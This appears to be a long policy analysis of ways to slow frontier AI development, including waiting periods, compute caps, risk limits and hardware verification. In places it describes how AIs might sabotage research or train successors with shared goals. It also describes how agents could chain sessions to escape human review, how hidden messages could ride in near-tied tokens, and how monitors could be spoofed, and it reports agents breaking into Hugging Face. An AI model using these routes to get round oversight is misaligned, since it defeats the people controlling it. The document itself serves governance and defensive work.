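People disagree a good deal about the model behind Lifland's estimate. It treats the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field as more of the same kind of research. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this assumption. They think the last step also depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data from other fields. METR's findings about Anthropic don't settle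 the question. If the last step does depend on such things, a rule that slows only AI research would probably delay it by less than Lifland estimates.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents an alternative model that separates two research skills: choosing small experiments whose results hold up at larger scale, and judging whether better test scores mean a more useful AI model. Its forecast depends heavily on how fast the second skill improves. If progress is slow, it predicts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029. If progress is as fast as in the first skill, the date is June 2027. This 20-month difference is at least four times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait.

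The delays are probably less sensitive to errors than the dates, because some errors cancel out when comparing two runs of the same model. But the delays still depend on the speed of progress. If progress is slower, an old AI model stays nearly as good as a new one for longer, so a given waiting period adds less time, though there is also more time to begin with.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

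Along with the 14-day wait, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January. Anthropic used the time partly to move staff to security and monitoring.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. His estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever the company's researchers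 have learned since November.

Both may be right, since a company can fall behind its rivals without much change in when dangerous AI arrives. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day wait for every new model would gain several times as much time as one six-week postponement. The security work may be the more important result of the postponement, because thieves who copy a model's weights don't have to observe any waiting period.

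### The case for waiting

Today a developer can use a new model in its own research for months before anyone outside the company sees it. The AI Futures Project expects that, with a wait of several months, the public would usually get a new model before it started speeding up AI research. Before the model helped build a stronger one, outside researchers could look for faults in it, companies could repair the software flaws it finds, and governments could see what it can do.

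A waiting period allows a company to release a new model early but does not require it to. According to Parekh, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. If the pause outlasts a two-week waiting period, a new model could start doing AI research before the public has access to it. A law could instead start the waiting period at public release, but that would push companies to release models before their safeguards were ready.

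The wait also gives testers time to find signs that a model is working against its developer. The AI Futures Project argues that older, less capable models would do the research for longer, which would delay the point when the AIs doing it could sabotage it or train the next model to share their goals. According to The Straits Times, Amodei thinks even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Fourteen days is enough for a round of tests, but subtle sabotage could take far longer to discover.

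People who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to oppose this rule than most other rules. If they are right, an older model will do nearly as well, so waiting to use a new one will barely slow developers down. The rule has its largest effect if AI does speed up research a lot, which is when progress is most dangerous.

The rule would also apply without anyone having to decide that an emergency had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which the cycle of self-improvement sustains itself once AI's contribution to research outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. In this model, growth changes smoothly at that point, so a self-sustaining cycle may at first look like ordinary acceleration. A government that waited for clear evidence could easily act too late.

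A waiting period would be easier to check than a limit on risk, which depends on an assessor's judgment. Dean and Larsen propose a logging scheme in which each record of internal inference would name the model and list any AI research jobs it launched. An auditor could then look up the model's age to see whether it was allowed to do the work. Auditors would still have to classify the work and, as Lifland stresses, look for computing power that they don't yet monitor.

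### Too short, or too costly?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that there may really be six generations left.

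The forecasts above support him. In them, a 14-day wait causes a delay of two to five weeks, depending on the milestone, because research continues during the wait. For a 60- to 90-day wait, his method would give a delay of 12 to 18 months, compared with Lifland's estimate of five months at most. A longer wait increases the delay, but what the developer may do during the wait matters just as much as its length.

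In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not delay them that long. Amodei can answer that 60 to 90 days is only the starting point, and that the wait is one of five principles in his proposed law. Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment partly because companies need practice with the technique, but he would make the legal wait longer. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no waiting period discussed here would provide.

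Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever anyone else does. Amodei's reason for not waiting alone is that if Anthropic waited 90 days and its competitors didn't, it could lose much of its lead, which is seldom more than a few months, and with it some of its influence over the industry.

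That reason is weaker than it looks, because Amodei writes that good practices at one company spread to others through recruitment and publicity, and that this still works to some extent when the company is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cites this to question Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set an example, especially since he considers the example inadequate. Still, if Anthropic fell behind and its rivals ignored the rule, the most capable models would come from companies with no waiting period. A longer wait would do more good if all frontier developers had to observe it.

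How much a waiting period hurts a company depends mostly on its length. Companies can sell a new model from the first day, so they lose research speed rather than immediate revenue. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends to investor pressure. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors weren't worried about a two-week wait, though they would have much more reason to worry about nine months.

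The larger worry is that American companies would wait while Chinese ones didn't. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up much of it. The group replies that the lead is more durable than it looks, because Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models and methods and would also slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, which a waiting period wouldn't reduce. These arguments are a reasonable defense of a 60- to 90-day wait. The defense of a nine-month wait depends much more on whether China would slow down, and on whether the US could shorten the wait quickly if it didn't.

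## Limits on computing power used for AI research

A waiting period restricts which models may do AI research, but a developer can still run as many experiments, and as many copies of an older model, as its chips allow. An R&D compute cap limits that quantity by setting a maximum share of the developer's computing power that may go to making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with them. An external-inference minimum limits it indirectly, by setting a minimum share that must serve outside customers.

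Under a 30% cap, a developer could use the other 70% of its chips for customers or safety research, or leave them idle. Under a 70% external-inference minimum, at least 70% of its chips would have to serve customers, leaving at most 30% for everything else, including safety research and testing. The minimum is easier to check because an auditor has to confirm that the customers are real but doesn't have to sort the company's research by purpose.

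A minimum of 100% would leave no chips for training or experiments, so the rule would amount to a pause. Chips not serving customers would have to stand idle. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order such a pause with almost no preparation, as a stopgap until it had rules that allowed training to resume. Some progress would continue, since employees could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. The pause would also stop safety research that needs an AI company's chips. The group would like to exempt that research, but auditors would then have to tell it apart from capability research.

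People who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about whether to pause it. Lifland wants US companies to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about an agreement. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### One million chips

No public, audited figures show how frontier developers divide their computing power. Dean and Larsen give an illustrative division, and in August the AI Futures Project proposed a very different one. It would give at least 70% to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The two divisions compare as follows for a company with a million identical chips.

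| Use | Dean and Larsen's example of today | AI Futures Project's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 190,000 | 700,000 |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 20,000 | None |
| Capability research | 640,000 | 50,000 |
| Safety and other research | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| Safety classifiers | 40,000 | No separate share |
| Idle | 70,000 | No separate share |

Capability research would lose 92% of its chips, and customers would get more than three times as many as they do now. The company might have to cut its prices to find uses for them all. If customers already get much more than 21% of the chips, the change would be smaller, so a government should get audited figures before it sets the limit.

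Because the two minimums add up to 95%, a company with 7% of its chips idle would break the rule even if it did no capability research. Some idle chips are unavoidable, because hardware fails and new racks take time to start up, so the rule would have to count only chips in use or allow for some idle ones. Dean and Larsen do allow for them in their example of a slower pace, which gives about 20% to capability research, 51% to customers, and 11% each to safety classifiers and other research, and leaves 7% idle.

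A percentage limit also allows more research chips as the company grows. If the fleet doubled every year, a 5% share would exceed today's 640,000 research chips in less than four years. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests a fixed limit instead, such as zero or 10% of what companies spend on computing power at the end of 2026.

The AI Futures Project assumed, when modeling its proposal, that safety research would speed up capability research as much as adding another 5% of the fleet would. This is equivalent to a fifth of the safety chips doing capability research, which raises the total for capability research from 50,000 chips to 100,000. The one-fifth figure is a guess. If it were two-fifths, the total would be 150,000 chips, the same as under a 15% cap if safety research didn't speed up capability research at all.

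Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems doing research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more lasting. That is still more than twice the longest delay that Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period, though the two estimates may refer to slightly different milestones.

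Chips for safety research could also be taken from serving customers instead of from capability research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources in a mathematical model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

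If this is right, a safety minimum could bring most of the benefit with no delay to AI. However, in Gan's model the regulator cannot delay any capability beyond a deadline, which limits how much a slowdown can achieve. The result also depends on how much danger each additional chip used for safety research removes, which nobody knows. And in Dean and Larsen's example, the chips that serve customers couldn't supply enough, because raising safety and other research from 40,000 chips to 250,000 would take all 210,000 of them.

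In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety only once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210. Five points used to correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the requirement would start about one doubling before AI outperforms top experts. ptd admits this is not enough, but thinks that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent. The 25% figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety, which is a weak guide to how much AI needs.

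### Operations, chip-hours or money

Companies use several kinds of chips, so a regulator has to choose a unit before it can calculate the share of computing power used for research. It could count arithmetic operations, hours of chip use or money spent, but a company could reduce its reported share under any of them.

Training thresholds already count operations, but research's share of a company's operations depends on how they are counted. Chips serving customers spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory, while chips used for training spend more of it calculating. Suppose a company gives half its chips to each, and the customer chips perform 10% of the operations they could, while the training chips perform 40%. Research then accounts for 80% of the operations performed but only 50% of the operations possible. A company that can choose the method would likely report 50%.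 Lifland and colleagues raise this kind of objection to California's SB 27, which counts operations and lets each developer decide how to measure them. A developer with many types of chips could also assign them to jobs so as to make its research share look as small as possible.

Some computing operations also contribute more to research than others. Epoch AI points out that training a model to reason often improves it more, per unit of computation, than other kinds of post-training. A company under a cap would keep its most productive experiments and drop the rest, so halving the computing operations it uses for research would probably slow its progress by less than half.

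Dean and Larsen prefer to measure computing power in chip-hours, converted into a common unit such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Suppose a company has a million chips, half of them new and able to do four times as much research per hour as the old ones. Without conversion, the company can give its researchers 50,000 new chips and report a share of 5%, although they have 8% of the fleet's real research capacity. Conversion fixes this only if the ratio is right, and a chip that is four times as fast at training may be only twice as fast at serving customers. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their ratios so that outsiders could at least dispute them.

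A company could also assign customers far more chips than they need and leave most of the capacity unused. Dean and Larsen propose logging both chip-hours and the number of tokens processed, which would let an auditor notice that some chips were processing very few tokens.

A limit on computing power for AI research could be set as a spending cap, which is easy to understand and uses figures companies already track. However, a company that designs its own chips could charge its research team very little for them, while a competitor that rents chips pays the market price, so the same cap would allow the first company more computing. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a fixed cap would allow more research each year.

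An audit error of six percentage points would matter fairly little under a 20% cap, but under a 5% cap a company could use more than twice its limit without the audit detecting it. A complete pause may be easier to check than a 5% limit, because any training run an auditor finds would be a violation.

### Getting research done outside the cap

Under the AI Futures Project's division, customers would have 700,000 chips and capability research would have 50,000. If a developer could learn from even a tenth of the work its models did for customers, the 70,000 chips doing that work would contribute more than the 50,000 officially used for research. This is a realistic concern because agents produce long records of their attempts at real tasks, and a developer can train its next model on the successful ones. A ban on training with customer data would prevent this, but it would also stop the developer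 from using those records to correct faults that customers had run into.

A developer could also pay an outside firm for training data. The firm could use the developer's model, as a paying customer, to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, then sell the good ones back. The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would rule this out, but its boundary would be hard to define because many firms that sell writing or programming examples by human experts probably use AI somewhere in the process.

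If a company knows when a cap will begin, it can spend the months before generating data, then use its small research share to train on that data once the cap is in place. The AI Futures Project mentions this as a weakness of a pause, and it also applies to a cap. Giving companies less notice would limit how much data they could stockpile. Auditors could also record how much computing power went into each dataset and count it against the cap when the company used the data. The stockpile would lose some of its value anyway, since a stronger model learns less from a weaker model's attempts.

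A developer could also outsource experiments to a startup, whose research would not count toward the developer's share under SB 27. The developer might then license the startup's method, hire its staff or buy the company. A rule could count research by any firm that the developer funds or has an agreement with, but the developer could still buy a startup it had never dealt with.

Dean and Larsen point out that a company can misuse outside computing power or misclassify research without anyone deliberately lying, because a team under pressure to meet a target will tend to choose the most convenient interpretation of the rules. They therefore propose that each company state explicitly in its published reports that it is doing neither. A general promise to obey the cap is easier to interpret generously than a statement that the company bought no practice data from outside firms.

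### Limiting what agents may do alone

A government could also limit how long an AI agent may work on AI research before a person reviews the results, or require a person's approval before an agent starts a training run. These rules would take up employees' time more than computing power, and they address the worry that people will lose track of what goes into the next model.

A time limit of a few hours would hinder companies little today, since OpenAI's agents have needed human help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed. It would hinder them more as agents improved, giving them more reason to evade it. An agent could write notes before its time ran out and leave a fresh copy of the model to continue. A project could then go on for weeks without anyone looking at it, even though each session was short.

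The limit would therefore have to apply to the whole project instead of each session. Dean and Larsen's logs, which link jobs to agents, would make this possible. A regulator could give each human approval a budget of, say, 10,000 chip-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for ten hours. Once an agent and everything it had started had used up the budget, a person would have to review the work before it continued. The budget would have to be small enough for the reviewer to understand what the agents had done.

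Requiring approval only for large training runs would leave a bigger gap, because agents could still run thousands of small experiments and save the best methods for the next approved run. Lifland calls this buildup a "software overhang". When the run starts, the company can apply all the improvements at once, so capabilities may jump. Before then, a competitor could steal the improvements. An approval rule would keep a person involved in the decision to train, but slowing the research that comes before the run would also take a cap or something similar.

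### Experiments or researchers?

A cap will not slow research much if good ideas are the main constraint and testing them is cheap. If researchers have plenty of ideas and spend their days waiting for chips, it will slow research a lot. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

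speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by people and AI. With the same labor and a tenth of the computing power, research would progress at about 35% of its previous speed (10^−0.45). Labor would have to increase about 6.6 times to make up for the loss. A cap on computing power would probably reduce labor as well, since AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments.

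Tadepalli uses this reasoning to reinterpret METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips also speed up research. Allowing for them reduces AI's share to less than half. Anthropic would have sped up less without the extra chips, so it matters little for a cap whether AI deserves the credit for making them worth buying.

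Simulations with the forecasting model that Lifland used for waiting periods suggest a larger effect than Tadepalli's equation does. In the simulations, a tenfold cut in computing power for training, experiments and AI researchers makes progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Progress slows tenfold at first, then recovers somewhat because researchers keep finding algorithms that make better use of the remaining chips. The effect is larger partly because the cut also applies to the training runs that turn better algorithms into better models.

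How much time this gains depends on how far there is left to go:

delay = (slowdown factor − 1) × time remaining at full speed

A sixfold slowdown would delay dangerous AI by five years if it were a year away at full speed, but by only five months if it were a month away. A government that waits for proof that research has become dangerous may therefore gain much less time from a cap. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should be in place by about the time AI fully automates software engineering. In August, its members' median estimates of when that will happen ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile.

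*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about growth. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. But the model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments. This assumption rules out the runaway cycle that worries supporters of a cap, in which AI researchers improve software faster and faster on a fixed number of chips.

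Past discoveries give less reason to think a cap would work. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. He then tested how caps would have affected those discoveries, and doubts that caps alone would slow research enough. But he also found that the computing power used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. His data also covers only pre-training, whereas much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

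Chinese companies provide a rough natural experiment in how limited computing power affects AI research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and the shortage makes it harder for such companies to run experiments. China is still only months behind, but its developers also copy American work, so the small gap doesn't show that computing power matters little. If a cap slowed all the leading American companies at once, none of them would have a faster leader to copy.

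A large cut in research computing power would probably slow progress substantially, perhaps by a factor of three to six. This estimate is least certain for the period that matters most, when a company might have far more AI researchers than chips to run their experiments. Those researchers might learn to get more out of each experiment, and nobody has data on how much more.

### Caps, waiting periods and limits on risk

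A government could also limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate how dangerous a company's work was, and the company would have to stop or change that work if the estimate was too high.

| Limit | When it slows progress most | What auditors have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute cap | From the first day, even if people do the research | Which jobs improve capabilities |
| Waiting period | Once AI does most of the research | Which models are new, and whether they do AI research |
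| Limit on assessed risk | When assessors consider the danger high | How likely a catastrophe is |

elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period works better later. If one were much easier to pass into law, they would push for that one.

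A constant cap has a weakness: it adds most of its delay early. Suppose that, at full speed, AI would take twelve months to go from automated programming to automated research, and three more to outperform experts at nearly everything. A cap that slowed progress to a third of that speed would add 24 months to the first stage but only six to the second. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AIs available to help with safety research are more capable. A government could tighten the cap as models improved, but it would then need to measure their abilities reliably.

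A cap also gives a company no credit for choosing a safer but less efficient design, and may even discourage this, since the company has fewer chips to spare. The AI Futures Project therefore considers a limit on risk the ideal rule, if assessors can do their job well. In its example, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers that to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this works out at an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

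Those numbers are hard to accept as a safety standard, as the group recognizes. They also don't leave much room for delay. If each of three companies ran an independent 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months, slightly less than the year and a half the example allows for development at full speed. If regulation stretched development to three years, each company's monthly limit would have to be below 0.5% to keep the same total, and assessors would have to distinguish between 1% and 0.5% for an event that has never happened.

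Westover argues against relying on such limits now. Under the version he criticizes, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and halt development if it can't. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous models would probably go ahead with an official endorsement. He also objects that judging each deployment overlooks other dangers. Thieves could steal a company's research methods even if it never deployed a dangerous model, and a company that plans to stop just before its models become dangerous may not manage to stop in time.

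Amodei prefers rules closer to the ones Westover criticizes. Lifland reports that Amodei favors blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, and sees less promise in R&D compute caps. His proposed law would require a risk assessment each time a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block either step under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A company with good safeguards could continue at full speed, which matters to Amodei because he expects great benefits from AI and thinks it can be built safely.

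The disagreement is largely about whether assessors can recognize danger in time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after OpenAI had tested its models, which supports Westover's doubts. But a cap can't replace assessment. If auditors catch a model trying to sabotage its successor, the company should stop using that model rather than run it on fewer chips. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models, despite the problems he expects. Combining a fixed cap with the power to block particular models would therefore make more sense than using either alone, at least until assessors have a better record.

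In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later. Much of the work is the same for every mechanism, because a company with unreported chips could evade a cap, a waiting period or an order to stop a dangerous model.

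## Technical checks on what the chips are running

The logs that auditors read come from the company's own software, so a company willing to falsify them can hide a training run. Technical checks use evidence that is harder to fake, such as outputs that someone else can reproduce, statements signed by the chips, and records of the data entering and leaving a building.

A checker may want proof that the declared model produced a set of outputs, that a group of chips did only inference, or that the chips did no undeclared work. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo applies the first claim to a company's internal AI research, where the proof would show that the model doing the research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. An auditor enforcing a waiting period would need similar proof.

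| Claim | Main checks | What the checks assume | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared model produced these outputs | Re-running a sample; attestation | The records are complete, or the chip's security holds | Re-running works in tests on small models; attestation is on sale |
| The chips did only inference | Limits on data passing between machines | Training needs far more communication than inference | Small prototypes |
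| The chips did no undeclared work | Recording all traffic; accounting for all computing capacity | There are no secret connections, and capacity is known accurately | Pilots for traffic; no tamper-resistant meter on chips |

These checks apply only to chips the checker knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task.

### Re-running a sample of outputs

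To let a checker test the first claim, a company keeps a record of each request, the answer and the settings it used. The checker picks some of these records at random, runs the requests again on a trusted machine and compares the answers. The company has to hand over a hash of every record before it learns which ones the checker will pick. Otherwise it could correct any false records among them.

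Suppose 1% of the declared outputs are false, meaning that some other model produced them. If the checker re-runs 500 random outputs, the chance that at least one of them is false is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The result is almost the same whether the company produced a million outputs or a trillion, so sampling takes little compute. Rare cheating is harder to find. If only 0.01% of outputs are false, a sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one, and the checker would need to sample about 46,000 for a 99% chance. Re-running declared outputs cannot show whether the company produced others that it didn't declare.

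The checker also has to recognize a false output, which is difficult because even an honest operator's machine often gives different answers to the same request. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. If a chip keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order depends partly on how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the Chinese model Qwen-3-235B received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the token with the highest probability.

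Software that fixes the order of the additions can remove most of this variation, as long as the checker has the same chips and programs as the company. DiFR is meant for cases where they differ. When the software picks a token, it adds random noise to the model's score for each candidate, and the highest total wins. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. If the checker uses the company's seed, the noise is identical and only rounding should cause differences. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. For each token, the checker calculates:

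gap = checker's score for its own choice − checker's score for the company's choice

Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so it produces small gaps. A different model produces larger and more frequent gaps, and the checker averages them over many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Within 300 tokens, they could detect almost perfectly when a provider had compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way to save money. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the provider and checker used different chips, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect the smallest changes to the largest model. The method requires no extra computation from the provider, and the checker can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as a model writes one.

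These results are for a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest samples. At that setting, a checker that tested 500 honest answers one by one would get about five false alarms, which is also how many false outputs it would expect in 500 answers from a company that cheated 1% of the time. The 99.3% is therefore the chance of picking a false output, and the chance of proving it false may be much lower. A substitute model that behaves very differently would still stand out.

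An older method, TOPLOC, compares numbers inside the model instead of the chosen tokens. The provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, and the checker recalculates them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compressed weights. Their version, Activation-DiFR, detects four-bit compression from two tokens and sends 25% to 75% less data than existing methods. Neither method proves that the model chose the text, because a company could write the text itself, run the declared model over it and record matching values.

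A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, one system takes 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single step. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days, so a checker could request proofs for only a tiny random sample. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies how to verify AI agreements, and its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* keeps this approach as a fallback in case the technology matures.

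### Statements signed by the chip

Attestation is a signed record, produced by hardware, of the software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine loads a program, the hardware calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with the key. A checker then compares the hash with those of approved programs. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that attestation can already show that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. It can also show what code is running in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the machine that protects code and data from the machine's owner. The checker does not have to see the model's weights or the customers' messages.

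Microsoft sells a service that does this for language models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's public policy for the service specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. The paper also mentions that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference, whereas Ansari found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI. Both may be right, since Anthropic may have published a design without offering it as a product. Ansari thinks companies could add attestation to their main services within two to three years, because the technology exists and they have simply not offered it.

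The method depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and on nobody extracting a key. A government that has the chips and good laboratories could try to extract one and, if it succeeded, sign false statements with it. Attestation also doesn't show why a company is running an approved program, and it covers only the machines the checker asks about.

### Recording the traffic

Re-running a sample can't find undeclared outputs, but those outputs still have to leave the data center, where a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, can copy them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures, hashes and timestamps everything going in or out. The checker keeps only the hashes, which don't reveal the contents. The checker can later pick a stretch of traffic and ask the company to show which declared job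 produced it. If the company alters its records or leaves out a job, the hashes won't match.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of tapping a data center's links to the outside world is less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center. Tapping the much heavier traffic between machines inside the building is harder. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, taps on the connections between individual chips would be very difficult to install, while taps farther out would be easier to install but show less of what each chip is doing. If the chips encrypt what they send to each other, the company would also have to supply extra information to make the recordings useful.

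MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective, so a checker would also have to look for ways to bypass them, such as concealed radios and signals sent through the power supply.

A company can also hide a message in ordinary answers by choosing between nearly tied tokens and blaming the result on rounding. If 2% of tokens offer such a choice and each choice carries one bit, a billion tokens can carry about 2.5 megabytes, which is enough for the code of a new training method but far too little for a large model's weights. Re-running the model more exactly would leave less room for such messages.

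### Accounting for every operation

A company can prove that it did no undeclared work by showing that its declared work used up all of its computing capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding up the operations in every verified job and comparing the total with what the data center could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar argument using chip-hours, where the company has to show that it had too few unverified hours to commit a violation.

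The share of computing left unaccounted for has to be very small. A data center with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a 30-day month. If the company accounts for 95% of that, the other 5% is about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one and a half times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. An error that looks minor in an audit could therefore hide the training of a whole model, although not one near the frontier of late 2026.

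It is also hard to measure how much computation a chip has done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and low-level software can access them. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

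Electricity meters are available now but measure computing only roughly, because the energy a chip needs per operation varies. Suppose an operation normally takes 10 units of energy, but a cheater finds a way to use 8. With 100 units, the cheater can do 12.5 operations while declaring 10. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that many different workloads can produce exactly the same power readings. The readings can therefore put an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing, but they can't show how much took place.

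Software can also guess from power use, network traffic and chip activity whether a job is training. Such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari's hardware review, but only in clouds where nobody was trying to fool them.

### Data centers that can only do inference

An inspector could refit a data center so that large training runs no longer work there, instead of watching for them. In an ordinary training run, many copies of a model process different data and, after each step, exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust every weight. Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with each other, and only text goes in and out.

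*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data a group of chips must exchange to train or serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Training would produce about 1.3 terabytes of gradients per step, so the group would have to exchange around 10¹¹ bytes a second. A group of 72 chips serving the model to customers needs roughly 10⁶ bytes a second. At a limit of one megabyte a second, exchanging the gradients for a single training step would take more than two weeks.

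They also built a small prototype of two machines with two chips each. Training sent one to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. They then tried DiLoCo, a method in which the machines train separately and combine their results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor easily detected. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second against a limit of one megabyte a second. Loading a model also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for approved weights.

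The prototype's monitor is software running on the company's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A physical change would be harder to reverse. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones that carry about 100 megabytes. An inspector could then add devices that limit each rack to perhaps 100 kilobytes a second. According to the essay, both steps are feasible within a year.

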